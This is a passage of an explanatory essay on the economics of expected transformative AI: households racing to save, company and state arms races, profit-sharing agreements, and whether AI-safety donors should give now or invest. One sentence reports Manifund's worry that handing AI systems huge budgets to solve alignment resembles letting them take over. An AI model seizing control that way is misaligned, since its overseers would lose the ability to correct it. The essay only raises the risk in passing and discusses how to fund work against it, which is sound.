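| Forecast | How much wealth matters (λ) | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
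|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.5% | 15.4% |

One-year rates more than triple once wealth matters at all, but increasing its importance further raises them only a little. Metaculus forecasts give more probability to the next few years, so they raise short-term rates the most.

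A rough calculation using the model's numbers shows why the incentive is so strong. Before anyone expects transformative AI, a household's capital is worth about nine and a half years of its spending, so adding 1 percent to that capital costs about 9.5 percent of a year's spending. If transformative AI arrives, the household collects 1 percent more of the AI workers' wages every year, forever. Households in the model are very patient, so this extra income is worth about ten times what they gave up. Even a 1 percent chance of arrival next year therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the return on saving.

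Households respond by saving around 80 percent of everything the economy produces. As capital piles up, each additional machine produces less, but households keep buying because capital is also a claim on AI workers. Bonds give no such claim in the model, so anyone who lends money gives up a chance to get ahead, and borrowers have to pay a high interest rate even though new machines earn little. Without the competition, households would expect to be rich later and would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years.

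Maresca admits that the savings rate is extreme and that real households would respond less.

### Why the race can leave everyone worse off

All the households in the model save the same amount, so none gets ahead. They give up most of their spending for shares they would have received anyway. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that Salib and Goldstein see between humans and AIs.

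In an example with two households, each earns 100 today and saves either 10 or 30. Later, AI workers earn 1,000, which the households split in proportion to their savings. The savings earn nothing else. Utility is logarithmic, and both periods count equally. For each outcome, the table gives the constant level of spending that would be equally good. If both save 10, for instance, each spends 90 today and 500 later, which is as good as spending 212 in both periods.

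| | Second household saves 10 | Second household saves 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First household saves 10 | Both get 212 | First gets 150, second gets 229 |
| First household saves 30 | First gets 229, second gets 150 | Both get 187 |

The first household does better by saving 30, whatever the second does. If the second saves 10, the first gets 229 by saving 30 and 212 by saving 10. If the second saves 30, the first gets 187 by saving 30 and 150 by saving 10. The same is true for the second household, so both save 30 and each ends up with 187, instead of the 212 each would get if both saved 10.

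The example leaves out the data centres and other equipment that savings pay for. If each unit saved made the later economy more than about eight units larger, both households would be better off saving 30. A race for capital can therefore benefit everyone if returns are high enough, but it would also bring the transition closer, which is good only if the transition goes well.

### How much depends on the assumptions

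Maresca's results depend heavily on the assumption that what households own on a single day is decisive. If taxes, luck or careless heirs reduced a household's lead by 5 percent a year, the extra return in the rough calculation would fall from 10 percentage points to less than 2. The model also fixes the number of AI workers. In reality, people could keep building data centres after the transition, so someone who owned little on the day could buy more later if they had some income.

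Governments could also distribute AI workers' wages without regard to wealth. If they divided half of those wages equally among households, the extra return on wealth would fall by about half. A household that expects this has less reason to race for wealth, even if its members are certain that AI will take their jobs.

The two forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and Maresca notes that the average household probably expects nothing like them. This makes racing for wealth more attractive to the few who do, because their neighbours' saving doesn't cancel out their own extra saving. They are in the position of the household that gets 229, though part of their gain comes at their neighbours' expense.

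The high interest rates depend on a more technical assumption, that only capital counts on the decisive day and bonds do not. Real investors can sell bonds and buy shares, though share prices would jump if they all did so at once. If bonds also counted, lenders would need no extra interest, and the rush to save would lower interest rates instead of raising them.

The American 30-year real yield was about 3 percent in August 2026, a quarter of the 12 percent that the model predicts with competition and less than half of what Cotra's forecasts imply without it. The simplest explanation for the gap is that most investors don't expect transformative AI as soon as the two forecasts do. They might also expect it but doubt that relative wealth will decide who benefits, or be unable to save much more than they already do. Or they might be racing by buying any asset they can, which would keep rates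 low. The savings rate is better evidence than the interest rate, because every version of the race requires people to save far more. No large economy saves close to 80 percent of its output, so a general race has not begun.

### A person with ordinary savings

For most people, the first savings are worth much more than later ones. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander considers an economy that grows a hundredfold, so that someone with $25,000 in shares today would have $2.5 million. Alexander therefore thinks it is important not to be very poor when the transition comes, and perhaps useful to be an oligarch, but that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune beforehand would bring little benefit besides pride.

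The arithmetic assumes that ordinary shares keep up with the economy. If they grew only a quarter as much, the $25,000 would become $625,000, still a lot for someone who had saved so little. The claim about pride also assumes that the benefit of extra money falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. That is probably true for most people, at least in what they want for themselves.

People with no savings might also be fine. Alexander estimates that after hundredfold growth, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep them as well off as they are today. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. This is reassuring if today's institutions survive, but 1 percent would still be a very large sum for its owners to give up. Alexander also accepts that workers in the first industries to be automated could fare very badly before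 the economy grows that much, and he recommends savings for that period.

Someone who races for wealth by working 30 extra hours a week for five years gives up about 7,500 hours, or 15 months of waking life. Suppose this raises their savings from $200,000 to $600,000. After hundredfold growth, they would have $60 million instead of $20 million. If growth never came, the extra $400,000 would be useful, but they could have earned it more slowly. *The Permanent Grind Class* describes how high earners in tech used to ask how much money they needed to retire and now ask how much they need to survive. Few of them are close to needing another $400,000 to survive.

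Alexander also objects that focusing on money would waste the last years before the transition. If these are the last years in which anyone can get rich, they are also among the last in which an ordinary person can affect what happens, so people who spend them getting rich give up more than usual. This objection applies to people who have something better to do with the time, and it doesn't justify neglecting an emergency fund.

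Wealth may not protect its owners. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that if AI can replace everyone, neither property nor shares in AI companies will save anybody, including billionaires. *Against the permanent underclass* adds that conspicuous wealth attracts confiscation, as when the general Sulla took control of Rome and seized the property of wealthy senators on the losing side. Small savers are less of a target, so the risk of confiscation is a stronger argument against trying to get very rich than against saving.

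Whether racing for wealth is ethical depends on how a person does it. Extra savings that only protect the saver's family do nobody much harm. Buying AI shares on the stock market helps the company only slightly, because the money goes to the previous owner. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, a $10,000 holding is less than a hundred-millionth of the company.

Working for an AI developer has a larger effect. If Anthropic's 5,300 staff together brought the transition forward by a year, the average employee would account for about 100 minutes, which the whole world would lose as time to prepare. The figure is lower if someone equally good would have taken the job, and an employee who makes AI safer might do more good than harm. Getting rich is a poor excuse for taking such a job, however. As Alexander points out, employees' main advantage is their company shares, and anyone can now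 buy those. Employees receive shares as part of their pay, while outsiders have to buy them, but people with such skills can usually earn a good salary elsewhere.

A commenter on *Against the permanent underclass* puts the moral objection more strongly, arguing that it is wrong to build a raft for oneself while most people drown, and that the raft will probably sink too. The commenter says people should build a raft for everyone or stay out of AI, and counts political campaigning and open models as suitable work but not alignment research at the big companies. Many safety researchers would dispute that list, since open models also help people who want to misuse them. The principle is more convincing than the examples, because someone who thinks faster development endangers everyone needs a better reason to speed it up than their own survival.

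### Companies and states

Companies racing to build compute face a similar dilemma with much larger sums. Suppose five companies compete for future profits worth $5 trillion today, and each wins a share equal to its share of the total spending. Each company does best to spend $800 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $4 trillion, and each makes a net gain of $200 billion. If they all spent a tenth as much, they would win the same shares and gain $920 billion each.

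Racing is rational for each company even though it leaves the companies worse off as a group. Others can still benefit, because customers get cheaper AI and suppliers sell more chips. This is why competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. The law makes less sense where the race also endangers people outside the industry.

Companies often justify racing by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise win. This can be right. Suppose a company believes that a catastrophe is 10 percent likely if it gets to transformative AI first, and 15 percent likely if a rival does. If racing raises its chance of being first from 20 to 40 percent, the overall risk falls from 14 to 13 percent. But its rivals will probably respond by going faster and testing less. If that adds more than one percentage point to the risk, racing makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The company may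 also be wrong about being more careful, since several companies can each believe they are the most careful and at most one of them is right. A company that relies on this argument should therefore be able to say what evidence would persuade it to stop.

Governments use the same argument about one another. Truex complains that AI companies seek the American public's support almost entirely by arguing that somebody else, probably in China, will build the technology if they don't. States have a better reason to race than households do. A household that falls behind can still rely on courts and perhaps a public income, but no court protects a state from a stronger one. Buying shares in a rival's AI companies offers limited protection, because the rival can freeze the shares.

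Two states that both race may end up no safer from each other and more exposed to accidents. Whether a government may accept that risk depends on whose interests it counts. Suppose racing spares a country of 330 million people a 5 percent chance of falling under a rival's control, but adds 2 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone on Earth. If both outcomes are equally bad for the people who suffer them, racing is worthwhile for the country's own citizens but far worse than not racing for the world as a whole, because on average it protects 16.5 million people from the rival's control and kills 160 million. The calculation changes if the rival would go on to dominate most other countries too, which is why people who disagree about racing often disagree about what the rival wants.

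A state can also give its citizens less reason to race for wealth by promising them an income. Sun (2026), in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, points out that most economists and AI experts don't expect the extreme scenario, but argues that a lasting underclass would be a policy choice and that governments should plan now. City Journal replies that generous payments would discourage people from working and so create the underclass they were meant to prevent. This concern is reasonable while there are still jobs, but it doesn't apply in the scenario the slogan describes, where nobody will pay for human work.

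### Agreements to share the gains

People who don't yet know who will win have a reason to agree on sharing. In the two-household example, suppose both agree to divide the later 1,000 equally, whatever each has saved. A household that then saves 30 would give up spending and gain nothing, so both save 10 and get 212.

If the households share only half of it equally, a household that saves 30 while the other saves 10 gets 209, slightly less than the 212 it would get by also saving 10. But if it expects the other to race, it does better by racing too, which gives it 187 instead of 184. Sharing half therefore prevents a race only if each household trusts the other not to race. If they share more than about 56 percent, neither has a reason to race whatever the other does.

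The best-known proposal for companies is the windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out in 2020. A company that signs promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, defined as a percentage of the world's output. Signing costs little at first, because any one company is unlikely to earn such profits, and it may win goodwill from staff and governments.

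In the example with five companies, suppose they all promise half of the $5 trillion to the public. Each company then spends $400 billion instead of $800 billion, because the prize is smaller. The public receives $2.5 trillion, while the companies' combined gain falls by only $500 billion, from $1 trillion to $500 billion. The other $2 trillion is money the companies no longer spend competing with one another.

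A promise to share the wealth from AI would slow only companies that are racing for profit. A company or state that wants control over the most powerful AI would have just as much reason to hurry if it gave the money away. A generous promise might even speed up development, if voters who expect a share stop objecting to data centres.

Five companies with equal chances of winning might all sign a clause to share future profits, but a clear leader has much more to lose by signing. The winner could later move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, pay them out as salaries, or ignore the promise if no government is strong enough to enforce it. A clause is therefore more reliable if it gives outsiders shares from the beginning, before anyone knows what the company will be worth.

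OpenAI once had an agreement of this kind. It capped investors' profits, and anything above the caps was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the caps in 2025, and the nonprofit received ordinary shares instead. Individual pledges are easier to make but harder to enforce. Alexander jokes that the worst case for a reader is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. Someone deciding how much to save can take some comfort from that, but a pledge leaves the giver free to choose who receives the money.

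## Whether altruists should spend now or invest

Donors who mean to keep their pledges still have to decide when to give. Money given before the transition might change how it goes, for example by paying for safety research or for campaigns to slow AI companies down. Money kept in AI shares might grow many times over, but it could arrive too late to influence the important decisions. A crash or an expropriation could also wipe it out.

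The saver's rule from earlier works for donors too, with good done in place of personal benefit. A donor should go on giving until the last dollar does as much good today as it could be expected to do later:

good done by the last dollar given today = chance that the money can still be used × gross return × good done per dollar later

### An example with a 20 percent yearly chance

Suppose a foundation that works on AI risk has $100 million invested at 10 percent a year, and that the transition to transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of happening each year. The transition is then more likely than not within four years. Suppose also that, until then, the last dollar given next year would do as much good as the last dollar given this year.

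If money becomes useless to the foundation at the transition, a dollar invested for a year grows to $1.10 but has only an 80 percent chance of doing any good. On average it does as much good as $0.88 given now, so giving now is better. If investments instead grow tenfold at the transition, and each dollar then does a tenth as much good as today, the invested dollar gains another 0.2 × 10 × 0.1, or $0.20. This raises its value to $1.08, so waiting is better. If there is also an even chance that the foundation loses its money in the transition, the value drops to $0.98 and giving now is slightly better again.

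A foundation that gave everything away at once would end up funding poor projects. If the good done by a year's grants rises with the logarithm of their total, and money becomes useless at the transition, the foundation should give away 20 percent of what it has each year. That means $20 million now and, if the transition hasn't come, $17.6 million next year. If instead having 1 percent more to spend after the transition would do as much good as having 1 percent more in each of five ordinary years, the best rate is 10 percent. Investment returns don't affect either rate, because they make each dollar less useful in the same proportion as they enlarge the fund.

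### Models of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model:

1. One funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has set aside for AI risk. They put this at $4 billion, growing by 20 percent a year at first and by 8.5 percent eventually.
2. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers. Doubling the spending on research speeds up its growth by only 23 percent. For influence, the figure is 15 percent.
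3. Research loses about 3 percent of its value each year. Influence loses half in less than three years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.
4. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. The first research and influence help only a little, further amounts help a lot, and eventually more makes hardly any difference.
5. The funder chooses the schedule that gives the best chance of success, allowing for uncertainty about when AGI arrives. Money left over afterwards counts for nothing.

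The table shows the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that the chance of success would have been 25, 10 or 4 percent if AGI had arrived in 2022. The article gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.

| Difficulty | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
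| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

When the problem is hard, the funder spends fastest if the median date for AGI is close, since there may be no later chance. If that date is far off, the funder does better to save until it can afford enough to matter, because small amounts of spending achieve little.

At the time, funders were spending at most 3 percent a year. The best schedules gave a relative increase of 2 to 39 percent in the chance of success over spending a steady 4 percent. Cook later ran the model with a range of values for almost every input, and the best fixed rate was only 4 to 6 percent. When the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards.

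These numbers are less reliable than the mathematics behind them. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to having "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". It also leaves out research funded by anyone outside the movement, and any chance that spending could delay AGI. Its estimate of the movement's capital, $32.3 billion, was soon out of date. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article came out, so donors who were waiting for the money to grow never got to spend it.

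*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, which used an earlier model, recommended spending about 3 percent a year once the median date for AGI was within a few decades, and less if that date passed without AGI. Its rates may be lower than Cook and Corlouer's partly because its model treated money left over after AGI as useful.

More recent estimates of how much to give each year are higher, because people expect AGI sooner. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) starts with a donor who gives the same amount every year until the transition, after which money no longer matters. If the transition is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, the donor should spread half the money over five years and half over ten. This means giving 15 percent of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five. With a full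 range of possible dates and a median of seven years, the donor starts at around 20 percent.

Dickens left out investment returns, and a commenter objected that funds specialising in AI might earn 50 to 100 percent a year. Dickens replied that a few spectacular years are no reason to expect more, since shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because in the foundation example the return did not affect the best spending rate, whereas taking account of how useful money would be after the transition halved it.

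### The case for waiting

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known defender of patient philanthropy. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) summarises his argument that donors who invest for a long time will have more money to give and will know more about how to use it. He accepts that the money might be lost or that later trustees might have worse values, but thinks the benefits outweigh these risks.

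The case for investing is stronger when other donors are impatient. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. The patient donors often invest everything for long periods. In the paper's simplest cases, impatient donors fund all the early work and patient donors fund all the later work. If a patient donor gave early, the money would partly replace what impatient donors would have given anyway.

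At 5 percent after inflation, a fund grows 132-fold in a century. Even with a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything, its expected growth is 17-fold. But with a 20 percent chance each year of a transition that makes the money useless, each year of waiting lowers the fund's expected value by 16 percent. Investing to give later therefore suits problems that will still exist in a century. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

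Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a conversation about unfinished research between the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson. MacAskill argues that, even if transformative AI is close, donors should save most of their money to spend during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself. By then, their investments could have grown 10- to 100-fold. Charities that struggle to hire good people today could buy AI labour to work on pandemic defences or on understanding how AI systems work. Donors who adapt faster than big institutions might also find extraordinary bargains.

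In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of its current budget by the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August 2026 by Manifund, an organisation that funds charitable projects, puts the figure at 30 to 50 percent. Spread evenly, that is 9 to 15 percent of the current budget each year, compared with about 1.5 percent for MacAskill's estimate.

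Manifund's main objection is that other donors hold AI shares too. A billion dollars might be half of all giving this year. If everyone's shares grow tenfold, it becomes $10 billion, but that might be only 1 percent of all giving by then, if donors are giving a trillion dollars a year. If a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving, the invested money would do a fiftieth as much good as it would if given now. In the foundation example, the value of having a dollar at the transition would fall from 0.20 to 0.004, and giving now would clearly be better.

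That calculation is too pessimistic about later giving. It implies that a trillion dollars from all donors would achieve no more than two billion does now. It also assumes that the new donors will support the same causes, when many will prefer hospitals or universities. But a dollar given later would still achieve less than one given now, because a field with a hundred times as much money would already have funded its best projects.

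Manifund also doubts that people will still be in charge by then, since giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks rather like letting them take over. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Mowshowitz argues more bluntly that by the time the money has grown, people will be dead, will have lost, or will be winning and have plenty of funding. He does not object to people saving for their own use.

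A participant in that discussion traced the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in how good they are, so money could still do a lot of good after the danger of extinction has passed. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has much less use for money then. Two people with the same forecast could therefore reasonably give at very different rates.

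The two sides disagree less about what to fund now. MacAskill agrees that the best gifts are often those that help people spend more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund replies that most ordinary gifts do this, because new organisations need years to learn what works and earn trust, and donors need practice. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building AI safety research in China, which would probably take a long time. A donor can't make up for a late start on such work by spending ten times as much.

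MacAskill's case is much weaker for small donors, as Forethought acknowledges. A gift of $1,000 doesn't use up the best opportunities, so the donor has less need to spread it over time.

### Shares that rise when the danger does

Donors who keep some of their money have to choose how to invest it. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) proposes "mission hedging": a foundation may do best to invest in companies whose activities it opposes, because it will then have the most money when those activities are at their worst. A foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares, and one that worries about AI might buy AI shares.

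Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar of safety funding does three times as much good in the fast case. A broad fund gains 50% in both cases. AI shares gain 150% in the fast case and lose 50% in the slow case, so their average return is also 50%.

| Where each dollar does more good | Good done per dollar in the broad fund | Good done per dollar in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
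| Fast progress (3 against 1) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Slow progress (1 against 3) | 3.0 | 2.0 |

AI shares do a third more good if money matters most when progress is fast, and a third less if it matters most when progress is slow. The second case is realistic because, if many safety donors hold AI shares, they will all be rich when AI does well and short of money when it doesn't. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that several major safety funders are heavily exposed. One person Chen consulted relayed an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is a reasonable defence of the hedge, but researchers would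 still need salaries after their funders had lost most of their money.

The strategy also concentrates risk on purpose. In the version published in 2019, Roth Tran notes that it uses the risks of individual companies, which ordinary investors try to diversify away. A foundation could be right that AI will advance quickly and still invest in a company that fails.

Some people object that a charity shouldn't profit from what it opposes. Buying listed shares helps a company very little, as the earlier calculation showed, but investing in a young private company pays directly for its growth. Selling shares can also be a useful way to express disapproval. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and is no argument against divestment in general.

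Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. If a foundation has $10 billion, 80 percent of it in AI shares, a law that slowed AI and halved the shares' price would cost it $4 billion. If the shares are a hedge, the foundation could afford the loss, because slower AI would leave it with less to do. But its staff and the organisations that depend on it might still hesitate to campaign for such a law, or persuade themselves that it was a bad idea. A funder could reduce the problem by letting people with no stake in the shares decide on grants for such campaigns.

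### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

The largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is increasing its spending quickly. It distributes money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

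Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the increase: its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donors. They want to build organisations that can use the new money well, so they value a dollar received today more than one received in two years. Manifund makes a similar argument. Staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient Giving's growth, which suggests that it couldn't sensibly give away a much larger sum this year.

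Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The nonprofit still benefits financially if Anthropic's share price rises.

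Coefficient Giving has promised some future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). This is the opposite of mission hedging, since the need for nets doesn't rise when AI companies do well. The pledge makes sense for a funder that cares about several causes and is already heavily exposed to AI.

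Much larger sums may come from Anthropic. Its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its listing, into a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026). Pollard cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving for all causes. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be more than three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

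Little of this money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan (2026) warned in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies going public.

Employees who can sell their equity face the same choice about timing. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* advised against hurrying, because donors will understand their options better in a year. The commenter had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, which can give only to charities, and now thought the best opportunities lay elsewhere. Waiting a year to learn more is sensible if the transition is ten years away. But if the transition has a 20 percent chance each year of making the money useless, waiting is worthwhile only if what the donor learns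 makes each dollar at least 14 percent more effective, even if the money grows by 10 percent in the meantime.

Donors who wait may also change their minds. MacAskill suggests that they guard against this by giving their money irrevocably to an independent foundation with fixed aims. The Anthropic founders haven't done this. Their pledge is voluntary and they can revoke it (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Its value also depends on the share price. Even if the price holds and the founders keep their word, giving the money away evenly over 20 years would mean donating only about $17 billion in the first three years.
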